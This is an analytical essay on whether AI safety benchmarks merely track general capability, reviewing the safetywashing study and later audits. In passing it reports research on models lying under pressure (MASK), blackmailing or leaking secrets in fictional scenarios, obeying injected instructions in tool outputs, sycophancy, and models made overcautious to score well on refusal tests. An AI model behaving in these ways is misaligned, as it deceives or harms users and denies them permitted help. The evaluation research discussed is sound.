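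A better explanation may be what each test rewards. A model passes ANLI, AdvGLUE and ImageNet-A by finding the right answer, and capability is largely the ability to do that. It passes a jailbreak test by not producing something harmful, which a weak model may manage through incompetence. The base models' results support this explanation. Their capabilities correlations on the three jailbreak tests lie between −61.5% and −79.2%, far more negative than those of the chat models. The correlation is −65.5% even when they receive the harmful request without a jailbreak. Base models have had no special training to refuse, so the more capable ones are probably just better at writing what the user asked for.

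The gradient result also needs careful interpretation because Ren and colleagues compared different sets of classifiers on the two image tests. They ran ImageNet-A on ordinary networks and PGD on adversarially trained networks, many of which had the same design but were trained against stronger or weaker attacks. Adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so part of the −41.8% reflects differences in the strength of those attacks, and the figure is weak evidence about what happens as networks grow.

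### Leaving some problems to scale

The paper's main criticism is that researchers have treated one quality as two because it has two names, a mistake psychologists call the jangle fallacy. If ANLI, which is meant to measure adversarial robustness, ranks models in the same order as tests of reasoning ability, then an ANLI leaderboard gives researchers little reason to do anything except build models that reason better.

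Ren and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell by reasoning alone which safety benchmarks duplicate measures of general capability. One argument they distrust is that robustness must be separate from capability, because a person who becomes more resistant to poison doesn't become more intelligent. Another is that robustness must be a capability, because self-driving cars are rare and the reason is that they aren't robust enough. A third is that scale will solve the problem, because a superintelligence would never fall for a few altered pixels. Each argument sounds reasonable, but each applies about equally well to ANLI and to jailbreaks, even though scores on the two correlate with capabilities in opposite directions. They therefore ask the makers of every new safety benchmark to measure and report its correlation with capabilities.

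Its advice on what to work on borrows from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton observed that methods that make good use of more compute keep outperforming clever methods designed for a fixed amount, because compute keeps getting cheaper. The paper similarly argues that developers will keep training larger models whatever safety researchers do, and that those models will have more of any safety property that improves reliably with capability. Work to improve such properties in today's models will soon be obsolete, so safety researchers should choose problems that will remain, or get worse, as models grow.

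By this reasoning, a researcher in 2024 had good reason to work on jailbreaks rather than spend years raising ImageNet-A scores. The argument holds only if the benchmark "meaningfully captures a desired safety property", a condition that Ren and colleagues state themselves. A high correlation shows that larger networks will label more of ImageNet-A's dragonflies correctly, but not that they will stop making dangerous mistakes on the road. That depends on how well ImageNet-A represents those mistakes, which the correlation doesn't measure. Ren and colleagues also don't claim that larger models are safer overall. More capable chat models are much less safe on tests of knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or mount cyberattacks, with correlations between capability and safety of −81% to −88%.

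The same reasoning leads to a different standard for new techniques. Suppose someone invents a way of training models to resist jailbreaks that works better on larger models. Once developers adopt it, the capabilities correlation of jailbreak tests will rise. Ren and colleagues would count this as a success, because scaling would then solve the problem and researchers could move on. A benchmark's capabilities correlation therefore depends on the training methods in use at the time, and the paper recommends measuring it again as those methods change.

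A method isn't necessarily capability research just because scores on the benchmark used to test it correlate highly with general capability. Ren and colleagues name three robustness projects by Hendrycks and his collaborators that they believe did make differential safety progress. These are AugMix and PixMix, which train networks on mixed-up versions of pictures, and *The Many Faces of Robustness*. A team can show such progress by holding the network fixed and changing only the training method. Ren and colleagues doubt that this practice can last once a benchmark has a popular leaderboard, since anyone can raise their score faster by switching to a larger network. They cite corruption robustness, where Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed measures that adjust for ordinary accuracy, but later researchers drifted back to measures that don't. In OOD detection, holding the model fixed is still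 common.

### Three incentives

Some safetywashing is plain confusion, but Ren and colleagues also describe three incentives for it. The first is association, since readers assume that work from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher concerns safety, even if the same paper under other names would pass for ordinary capability work. Companies also have a public relations motive, particularly when regulators or the public are watching them, because they can point to a rising "safety" score as proof of responsibility. Finally, researchers seeking funding have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when the funder cares about safety.

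The paper has no data on how often any of this happens. It gives one example of a misused benchmark, from research on social bias. BBQ asks questions such as which of two people committed a crime. When the text doesn't say, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The benchmark's makers also included questions that the text does answer, as a check on reading comprehension. Scores on these comprehension questions have a capabilities correlation of 76.8%, against −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported the comprehension questions as a safety result for its Gemma models. A clear warning from a benchmark's makers may therefore not prevent misuse, though the cause here could as easily have been carelessness as public relations.

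A company could also use robustness benchmarks to present capability gains as safety progress. For example, it could truthfully announce that its new image model makes far fewer errors on "natural adversarial examples", and few readers would know that this improvement was to be expected from the model's ImageNet accuracy.

### Later studies

Several groups have since reused or extended the method, mostly on language models. Their results support the general finding that many safety scores correlate with capability, but suggest that individual correlations are less stable than they appear in a single table.

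Later work supports a weaker version of the result for jailbreaks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models released in 2024 and 2025, many of them commercial, and measured capability by two tests of knowledge and scientific reasoning. They measured resistance to jailbreaks by placing 50 forbidden requests inside three published jailbreak prompts. Among 21 models, resistance had an 8% correlation with capability. In an expanded set of 41 models, the correlation was 34%, with a plausible range from 3% to 60%. The negative correlations of 2024 have not reappeared, perhaps because developers now put more work into refusals, or because the attacks and the capability tests are different. Capability still does not reliably predict which models resist jailbreaks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), an analysis of a large public competition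 to attack AI agents, likewise concluded that security does not necessarily rise with capability.

Developers' choices may explain some of the differences in jailbreak resistance that capability doesn't. Wang and colleagues adjusted the jailbreak rankings for capability and found that differences between developers accounted for roughly 57% of the remaining variation, although only seven developers had enough models to compare. They also found that models which resisted jailbreaks tended to score as safer on AgentHarm, a separate benchmark that asks AI agents to carry out harmful tasks in several steps, with a correlation of 72% after the adjustment for capability. Two tests of much the same failure should correlate like this if both measure something besides capability. However, AgentHarm shares a flaw with the jailbreak tests, which is that it counts a bungled attempt at a harmful task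 as safe.

The study also shows how much a benchmark's correlation with general capabilities can depend on the choice of models and metric. One of its benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of an agent's actions and say which are unsafe. Among the first nine models tested, the rate at which models correctly cleared harmless records had an 85% correlation with general knowledge, which would have made it look like a measure of general capability. Among 20 models, the correlation was 16%. When the researchers scored the same judgements by the average of accuracy on harmless records and accuracy on unsafe ones, the correlation was 71%.

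*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which shares authors with the safetywashing study, follows that study's advice to design benchmarks whose scores don't track capability. It measures a language model's honesty separately from its accuracy. The researchers first put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a press statement. They then ask it about the same fact three times without pressure to find out what it believes, and count a lie whenever its statement under pressure contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. An older test that mixed the two could have shown larger models becoming more "truthful" while they lied more often. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of one small model, Llama-2-7B, by about 12 percentage points without changing the model.

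In the broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the quality each is supposed to measure and tested whether those in the same group ranked models alike. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Neither refusing harmful requests nor avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones tracked capability closely. Models that did better at one tended to do worse at the other, so a developer can get a good refusal score by making a model too cautious. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it was often the only bias result that companies reported for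 new commercial models.

Desai and colleagues also offer another explanation for part of the 2024 pattern. Benchmarks that use a language model to grade free-form answers tended to agree with one another, whatever they were supposed to measure, and in one analysis this shared format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. ANLI and AdvGLUE have a fixed set of answers to choose from, while jailbreak tests need a person or program to judge free-form text. This difference in format could therefore explain part of the gap between their correlations.

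A low capabilities correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is useful, as Ren and colleagues acknowledged. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested this in practice in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, using 11 of the same chat models and their published benchmark scores. They trained each model further by rewarding it for pleasing simulated users, half of whom were easy to exploit, such as users who wanted encouragement to start smoking. They then measured how much more harmfully each model treated the exploitable users than the others.

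In the three settings they tried, a model's earlier resistance to jailbreaks predicted essentially nothing about this harmful behaviour, with correlations of −9%, 7% and 21%. With 11 models, only correlations beyond about 60% can be clearly distinguished from chance, so they could have missed a modest link. When models had to infer from a user's tone what the user wanted to hear, those that were less sycophantic on the sycophancy benchmark at the start became less harmful (a correlation of −87%). General capability correlated strongly with the harmful behaviour in all three settings, but more capable models did less harm when the chatbot played a therapist and more when it gave general advice or discussed politics.

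## The view that safety and capability should not be separated

The 2022 criterion and the safetywashing study both count a robustness gain as safety progress only to the extent that it exceeds what growing capability would have brought anyway. Not everyone accepts this approach. The forum post *Alignment and capabilities* notes that programmers intend their systems to be capable, so a chess program that wins more often is both more capable and closer to what its makers wanted. The post adds that a 2018 OpenAI proposal to make AI safer through debate also improved the accuracy of image classification. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* encourages capability researchers to take up projects that advance both alignment and capabilities.

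A fuzzy boundary between safety and capability is a weak reason to stop distinguishing them. Proponents of this view make a better case when they accept that the two differ but argue that a safety gain counts just as much if greater capability caused it or came with it.

### Accidents prevented by scale

The simplest of these arguments has three premises:

1. If people use a system as much as before, and for the same things, fewer dangerous mistakes per use mean fewer accidents.
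2. A pedestrian who isn't run over benefits equally whether a new training method or a larger network prevented the mistake.
3. For a system like a driverless car, preventing accidents is a large part of what safety means.

It follows that robustness gained by scale is still safety, even if the new network sits exactly on the capability trend.

Hendrycks and Mazeika accept much of this argument. They write that a better safety metric can improve safety if all else is equal, but object that this is often not the case. The first premise is weak because it depends on that condition, and developers rarely improve a system without changing how it is used.

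Suppose the vision system in a fleet of driverless taxis makes a dangerous mistake on two trips per million. A larger network halves that rate, and the company expands from 10 million trips a year to 100 million.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes per million trips | 2 | 1 |
| Taxi trips per year | 10 million | 100 million |
| Dangerous mistakes per year | 20 | 100 |

The fleet makes five times as many dangerous mistakes even though each trip is twice as safe. The yearly number of mistakes is the error rate times use, so it falls only if the rate drops by a larger factor than use grows. To keep the yearly number below 20, the company would have needed an error rate under 0.2 per million.

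The accident argument is right about the level of safety, which here is the error rate per trip, so a passenger should prefer the new taxi. The 2022 criterion instead concerns what research adds beyond the default. If the larger network would have been built anyway, a safety team that lowers the rate further, from 1 to 0.8 errors per million trips, has contributed only that reduction of 0.2. At the new scale, this prevents 20 errors a year, as many as the whole fleet used to make.

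Total risk also depends on how much people use the system, how much harm each mistake does, and what would have happened without it. Suppose the 90 million extra trips replace trips by human drivers, who would have made four dangerous mistakes per million trips, or 360 in all. The yearly total for taxis and drivers together then falls from 380 to 100, even though the taxis' own total rises from 20 to 100. But if nobody would otherwise have made the extra trips, the taxis' rise is a real increase in danger.

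People can also start using models for riskier work. In *When Safety Research Stops Being Safe*, mehdielamine imagines a laboratory in 2026 where models follow rules better every quarter, but the stakes rise faster than rule-following improves because the models get more autonomy. Misuse can also raise the stakes, since Ren and colleagues found weapons knowledge in more capable models.

Some people go further and say that capability research is safety research, because being safe is a special case of being capable. A short forum post, *the special case fallacy*, replies that going to the moon is a special case of getting far from the earth, and a ladder gets you farther from the earth, but nobody should build ladders to reach the moon. It adds that good performance on typical inputs and good performance on the worst ones can compete for the same resources inside a network. The ladder comparison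 works against equating the two kinds of research, but not against the more modest claim that larger networks make fewer dangerous mistakes. If that claim is true, scale prevents some accidents even if it never prevents the rest.

### Tying safety to capability

Another argument is that it is better for safety to rise with capability than for the two to be independent, because developers are likely to keep training more capable models in order to compete. If a safety property improves whenever they do so, nobody has to persuade them to fund it or to delay a release until it is ready. A property that needs separate work on every new model may not get that work.

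Ren and colleagues agree in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the post that accompanied their paper. They write that "the ideal" is to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capabilities. This seems to conflict with their advice to look for problems and benchmarks that don't track capability.

There is no real conflict, because a low correlation can help someone choose a problem even if a high one can later be a sign of having solved it. One of the paper's authors explains in the comments that an early draft grouped models into classes by training technique, such as human feedback, adversarial training or unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model). A correlation makes most sense within a class, where it indicates what will happen if developers scale up the current technique. A new technique starts a new class, in which safety may improve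 faster.

Suppose that models of every size trained with today's recipe resist 40% of jailbreaks. Scaling won't help, so the problem deserves attention. Now suppose that a new recipe also gives 40% for the smallest model, but adds five percentage points each time training compute doubles. Resistance rises to 60% after four doublings and 80% after eight. The inventors of the new recipe have made differential progress, because the old recipe would have left the larger models at 40%.

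The example also shows a weakness in the two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for. A team that tried the new recipe only on the smallest model would find no safety gain and might abandon it. Testing a method at several model sizes would fix this. The argument for tying safety to capability is therefore a reason to improve the 2022 test, not to drop it, because the test still compares what happens with what would have happened by default.

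This strategy fails if the benchmark misses the real danger. It is also limited where safety depends on a model being unable or unwilling to do something, as with weapons knowledge. A commenter on Ren and colleagues' post suggests that developers could reverse even the correlation between capability and weapons knowledge by applying unlearning to their newer models, but the improvement would then come from the unlearning, which someone would have to keep doing.

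Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for more separation. They want hard limits on what a model may do to be a separate goal from alignment, which they say often depends on context and preferences. The limits should hold even when someone deliberately tries to get around them. A general tendency for larger models to behave better would not meet that standard, because an attacker could exploit the exceptions.

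Tying safety to capability also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which one they are paying for, especially where the two are closely linked. In the discussion under *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, a commenter worries that companies could collect alignment subsidies by presenting capability work as safety work, and asks whether a government could tell the difference.

### Research with side effects

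Hendrycks and Mazeika advise cautious researchers to avoid adding to general capability. The best-known defence of research that does add to it comes from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback (often called RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, looks back on that work. His case runs roughly as follows:

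1. Researchers can study hard safety problems more productively once they have built the basic solutions and seen where they fail.
2. Human feedback was one of those basic solutions, and more ambitious proposals use many of the same parts.
3. The work sped up AI only slightly, because few people were doing it, they weren't aiming for speed, and companies would have developed the method once it paid.
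4. Research is worth doing if its benefits exceed its costs, even when faster AI is one of the costs.

Christiano gave a number for the third premise, in what he called a wild guess. He estimated that between 2017 and 2020 he had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. He thought each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure, and he did not claim that all progress on human feedback is progress on alignment.

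The replies focused on ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. One critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought that much of the success came from a convenient chat interface and from a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought the public would soon have noticed anyway.

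Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first appeared. After the critic estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised it by 2–5%. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the critic expected the new money to go more directly into building powerful AI. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the effect of human feedback alone must be smaller. There is little evidence for either estimate.

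Another commenter argued that if companies would have adopted human feedback anyway, the safety research achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capability. Christiano replied that doing something sooner can matter even if it was going to happen, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that the dilemma fails. But by the same reasoning, if he discounts the harm because the method was coming soon anyway, he must also discount most of the safety benefits, which were coming soon too.

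*A note about differential technological development* raises a more serious problem for the fourth premise. It argues that advancing alignment more than capabilities is not enough to justify a project, because the scarce resource is serial time, meaning years of work that must be done in sequence. Suppose that powerful AI is 26 years away and that one line of safety research will take 25 years no matter how many people work on it, because each step depends on the last. A project that brings powerful AI two years closer leaves only 24 years, so it does harm unless it also shortens that line of research by at least a year, however much it helps elsewhere.

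The harm from losing a year early depends on when useful safety work gets done. Christiano expects most of it to come late, when researchers can experiment on systems close to the dangerous ones. In that case the lost year does little harm, but it does a lot if the bottleneck is slow theoretical work that could begin now. Benchmark scores can't show which is true, and the ratio of safety gain to capability gain doesn't account for timing.

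Most research on adversarial training and OOD detection deserves less criticism for speeding up AI than research on human feedback does, because it rarely adds to general capability. If it does speed up AI, it probably does so by making products easier to sell.

### Robustness and the decision to release

Companies hold back products that fail too often, and driverless cars are the usual example. Better robustness lets companies sell these products, and the revenue pays for larger models. On this argument, robustness research is capability research even if it doesn't improve ImageNet accuracy.

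Hendrycks and Woodside had already addressed this objection in 2022. They conceded that safety is commercially valuable, so even a pure safety improvement could bring dangerous AI sooner, but they thought this effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They also thought the same reasoning would count against talking about existential risk, since that draws attention and investment to AI too, yet few people concerned about the risk would conclude that they should keep quiet.

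They wrote this some months before ChatGPT, and the later dispute gives some reason to doubt the "very small". Christiano's critic pointed to Sydney, the erratic chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which was apparently built without reinforcement learning from human feedback. The critic argued that Sydney's behaviour made it commercially unviable, and that human feedback had made ChatGPT a product. Others in the discussion suspected that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. If the critic is right, preventing bad answers can have great commercial value.

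Still, the argument does not distinguish what a model can do from how widely people use it. A classifier that copes with fog does not get better at other tasks just because a taxi company can now sell rides. The argument does matter for the taxi calculation, which simply assumed that use grew tenfold. If the company expanded because the error rate had halved, then the robustness gain led to the 80 extra mistakes, along with whatever good the 90 million extra trips did. The same could happen with a gain that did not come from scale, so a method can pass the 2022 test and still increase the number of accidents. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues more generally that technical safety advances sometimes make humanity less safe.

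### Safety as a property of systems in use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raise a different objection in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model. Their main example is a phishing email, which can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the language model never sees. To refuse to write such emails, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. They therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

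They make the claim mainly about misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents and hostile inputs, which are the subject of most robustness benchmarks. But the setting clearly matters for accidents too. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of an app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. If it misclassifies a bratwurst, nobody is hurt. The same error rate in a taxi's pedestrian detector could kill people, or do little harm if the taxi has other sensors and drives slowly.

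This argument is a problem both for people who count every robustness gain as safety and for those who subtract the capability trend. Both start from a model's score, and a point on ImageNet-A doesn't correspond to a fixed number of accidents prevented. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements for either side are unhelpful. Robustness is a reasonable thing to improve in the model, since every product built on a classifier that fails in fog starts with that weakness.

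Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on releasing models is useful for judging what such work is worth. They recommend assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, given the defences already in place. For the taxis, that means comparing them with last year's network and also with the human drivers they replace, on the same roads and with all the taxis' sensors working.

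## What a correlation across models can and cannot show

ImageNet-A scores rank classifiers in almost the same order as ordinary ImageNet accuracy does. A researcher who raises ImageNet-A scores could still have made safety progress, because this correlation only compares different models with one another. Measuring differential safety progress requires comparing how a model turned out with a method to how it would have turned out without it.

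### A method that helps every model equally

Suppose a new training method adds five points to every classifier's robustness score without changing its ordinary accuracy.

| Ordinary accuracy | Robustness score without the method | Robustness score with the method |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 15% |
| 65% | 18% | 23% |
| 70% | 30% | 35% |
| 75% | 41% | 46% |
| 80% | 55% | 60% |

The rank correlation between accuracy and robustness is 100% in both columns because the order of the models is the same. But every model is now five points above the old trend, and by Hendrycks and Mazeika's test all five points are differential progress. The correlation would also have stayed at 100% if the method had lowered every model's robustness by five points.

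The worry about safetywashing still applies to this benchmark. A developer who announces a score of 46% may have used the new method on the fourth classifier, or may have trained an ordinary classifier with about 77% accuracy. Readers need the accuracy figure to tell which.

The Brier score is a real case. Among ImageNet classifiers, Ren and colleagues found a 98.5% correlation between this score and accuracy, and they call it highly misleading for comparing models. But they accept that it may isolate calibration well when researchers compare calibration techniques on a single model. The reason is that the Brier score is the sum of two terms, one for miscalibration and one that shrinks as accuracy rises. If a model is right 60% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, the terms are

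(0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28.

A technique that lowers the reported confidence to 60% removes the first term and improves the score to 0.24. All of that gain comes from better calibration, even if the Brier score is strongly correlated with accuracy across models.

### Slope and correlation

In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a reader called nostalgebraist asked why the paper paired correlation with slope when it described which benchmarks lend themselves to safetywashing. The two are closely related. For a straight line fitted through the models' scores,

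slope = r × (spread of safety scores ÷ spread of capability scores),

where r is the ordinary correlation and "spread" means standard deviation. Anyone who knows r therefore learns from the slope only how widely the scores vary. The commenter suggested reporting that variation directly, or else reporting only the slope, since the concern is about scores that rise a lot with capability.

Adamk, who co-wrote the post, replied that the team hadn't thought very closely about whether correlation or variation was better, and had mostly used correlations to have one standard measure for every benchmark. He agreed that the argument was more natural in terms of variation. If scores barely differ between weak and strong models, a method aimed at the safety problem will usually stand out. He added that scores can also vary little for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality.

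The slope matters more than this exchange suggests. A method's excess gain over the capability trend is ΔS − b × ΔC, where ΔS is its safety gain, ΔC is its capability gain and b is the slope. Two benchmarks can both correlate perfectly with accuracy even if one has a slope of 0.1 and the other a slope of 4. A method that adds three points of safety and one point of accuracy would beat the trend by 2.9 points on the first benchmark and fall one point short of it on the second, and a list of correlations would not reveal this difference.

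### Newer models and more safety training

Another commenter, shash42, pointed out that more capable models also tend to be newer and that their developers may have used more safety research in training them. Improvements caused by safety training could then be wrongly attributed to scale. Here is an invented example with two generations of language models.

| Generation | Capability scores | Resistance to jailbreaks, in the same order |
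|---|---|---|
| Older | 40, 45, 50, 55 | 32%, 36%, 30%, 34% |
| Newer | 60, 65, 70, 75 | 62%, 66%, 60%, 64% |

The rank correlation between capability and resistance is 76% across all eight models but zero within each generation. If the 30-point jump between generations came entirely from better safety training, someone who took the 76% to mean that scale was solving the problem would advise researchers to stop the work that produced the gain.

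The same commenter noted that people could game the measure by choosing models with many safety interventions, which would artificially lower a benchmark's correlation. In reply, adamk conceded that a correlation does not establish an intrinsic or causal link. It depends on the capability tests and the set of models, and it may not persist in more capable models or after developers adopt new safety techniques. He defended it as "a practical starting point" for working out which problems will persist with scale, and thought it made most sense among models trained with the same techniques, or even within one model family.

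The objection is weak for the ImageNet-A result. The classifiers in that set trained with robustness techniques such as AugMix and PixMix are versions of ResNet-50, an old and fairly small network, so robustness training was not concentrated in the most accurate models. The objection is stronger for chat models, because their developers differ greatly in how they train refusals.

Wang and colleagues provide a rough check by calculating separate correlations for six developers with at least four models each. They compared capability with two kinds of safe behaviour: resisting jailbreaks, and not blackmailing anyone or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios.

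| Developer | Models | Capability and resisting jailbreaks | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 64% | 59% |
| Anthropic | 5 | 67% | 71% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | 80% | −90% |
| Google | 4 | −40% | −60% |
| Meta | 4 | −40% | −40% |
| Mistral | 4 | −40% | −100% |

Weighted by group size, the correlations average 26% for jailbreaks and −14% for blackmail and leaks. The individual figures are weak evidence, because a correlation of −40% can easily arise by chance with only four models. Each developer also released its models at different times, so even these comparisons mix scale with changes in safety training. It would be better to compare models from one family released in many sizes, such as the eight Qwen-1.5 chat models in the 2024 study, which range from 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters.

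Desai and colleagues tested the effect of time more directly by repeating their analysis on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later. Their main findings held in both groups, including the link between several kinds of safety benchmark and capability tests. A jump between the two periods can't explain that link, but differences in developers and training methods within each group still might.

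*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined AI agents are to behave unsafely, reports a correlation of only about 10% between safety and users' ratings of general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was among the least safe models, while Claude 4 Sonnet was much safer than most models with higher ratings. These results are good evidence that a high rating doesn't guarantee safety. But the weak correlation doesn't show that scaling up a given training recipe has no effect on safety, because safety gains at one developer could cancel losses at another.

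### The networks behind the vision result

The choice of models matters just as much for the contrast between the correlations for ImageNet-A (97.9%) and the gradient attack (−41.8%), since only the second comes from adversarially trained networks. Of the 63 networks that Ren and colleagues attacked, 51 are versions of four kinds of ResNet, retrained with different strengths of adversarial training.

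Most of these networks come from Salman, Ilyas and colleagues' *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), which kept the training procedure fixed, so networks of the same ResNet type differ mainly in the strength of the attack used in training. The weakest attack changes a pixel value by at most half a brightness level out of 255, and the strongest by at most eight.

Stronger training lowers accuracy, so such a set can show a negative correlation even if better networks are more robust. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team trains a small and a large network at three strengths.

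| Strength of adversarial training | Small network: accuracy, robustness | Large network: accuracy, robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70%, 5% | 76%, 8% |
| Medium | 65%, 20% | 72%, 26% |
| Strong | 58%, 30% | 66%, 38% |

At every strength, the large network is more accurate and more robust than the small one. But the rank correlation between accuracy and robustness across all six networks is −49%, because the differences between strengths are larger than the differences between network sizes.

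Real networks show something similar. RobustBench lists 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, all tested at the same attack strength. According to *VanillaBench*, they average 73.1% accuracy on ordinary images, 8.5 points less than ordinarily trained networks with the same designs, but the ten most robust average 77.9%. Adversarial training thus lowers a given network's accuracy somewhat, but among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones are often more accurate too. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) likewise reports a medium-sized network that was both the most accurate and the most robust in its size class.

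*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared a different set of networks, 18 leading ImageNet classifiers of the time, and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. The sign of the relationship therefore depends on which networks a study includes, and the −41.8% figure mostly reflects differences in the strength of adversarial training.

Running both tests on the same networks would give a fairer comparison. Researchers could do this by running ImageNet-A on the adversarially trained networks. If those scores also fell as adversarial training got stronger, the contrast would be due more to the choice of networks than to the difference between static and optimised tests. Running the gradient attack on ordinary classifiers wouldn't help much, because they get almost everything wrong under a strong attack and their scores would be too similar to rank.

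### Benchmarks that change status

As Ren and colleagues allow, ImageNet-A and ANLI may have measured something distinct from general capability when they were new. Networks similar to ResNet-50 all score close to zero on ImageNet-A, and the small differences between them may depend more on how much they share ResNet-50's weaknesses than on how accurate they are. Once networks with other designs and much higher accuracy appear, scores spread out and overall accuracy can largely determine the ranking.

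If most models eventually score near the top, the correlation becomes meaningless again, because the models' ranking then depends on chance and labelling errors. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks from their main analysis because the best model scored barely higher than the median model on them.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* gives a similar example from language models in a footnote. It says that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common misconceptions, seemed to follow scale less closely among weaker models than they do now. It suggests the same may happen with sycophancy, which got worse with capability in its authors' 2024 data.

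Correlations from 2024 are poor evidence about whether robustness work from 2019 was safety progress when researchers did it. A team that raised ImageNet-A scores in 2019 may have fixed a weakness that better accuracy would not have fixed at the time. To find out, one would have to calculate the correlation using only the classifiers available in 2019.

### The 2026 audit

*Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues, is the most detailed test of how far such correlations depend on the choice of models. The researchers asked whether a developer choosing a model to run an agent could substitute one safety benchmark for another. They ran four benchmarks, with their official code and scoring, on up to 22 models from nine developers. In R-Judge, the model judges 571 records, and in AgentHarm, it is given harmful tasks. InjecAgent hides instructions in the material that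 an agent's tools return and checks whether the agent obeys them. AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but the researchers had results for only five models, too few to support a conclusion.

They measured capability with 500 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 198 difficult science questions from GPQA.

Eighteen models had scores on R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent, which ranked them quite differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it labelled only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. The benchmarks test different behaviour, so their rankings can differ even if no benchmark is faulty. A developer who swapped one benchmark for another might therefore pick a different model.

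When only seven models had scores, there seemed to be a trade-off. Models that were better at clearing harmless records on R-Judge did worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −64%. Among all 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 50% in one direction or the other. Even with 18 models, leaving out one developer's models could move the correlation to between −22% and 39%.

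R-Judge's correlation with MMLU fell from 85% on nine models to 16% on twenty. Noise in the questions is also unlikely to explain the drop, because random halves of R-Judge ranked the models in nearly the same order. The correlation fell because the set of models changed, and possibly also because the researchers replaced developers' published capability figures with their own measurements.

A simple formula gives a sense of how much chance can do. If two rankings of n models are unrelated, their rank correlation has a standard deviation of

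1 ÷ √(n − 1).

That is 41 percentage points for seven models, so a correlation of −64% is not very surprising. For nine models it is 35 points, and chance alone would seldom produce a correlation of 85%. The first nine models probably differed from the later ones in some systematic way.

For the 26 chat models in the 2024 safetywashing study, a correlation would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 20 points if there were no true relationship. ANLI's correlation of 81.5% is far too large to be due to chance. The three jailbreak correlations, between −28% and −43%, are only about one and a half to two standard deviations from zero. They make a strong positive relationship very unlikely, but they are weak evidence that more capable chat models are worse at resisting jailbreaks. Models from the same developer also tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger than the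 20-point figure.

The audit also compared the safety scores with behaviour outside the four benchmarks. More capable models did better on simulated customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 60%. After adjusting for capability, none of the safety scores predicted success on those tasks, but with about 19 models the study could reliably detect only correlations of roughly 62% or more. More capable models also seemed more likely to blackmail or leak information. The correlation between capability and safe behaviour was −44% among 21 models, but it shrank to −16% when the researchers expanded the set to 40, and both estimates are compatible with no relationship. Wang and colleagues treat all their analyses as exploratory because they planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

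R-Judge's headline score has a different problem. It uses F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The model o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702.

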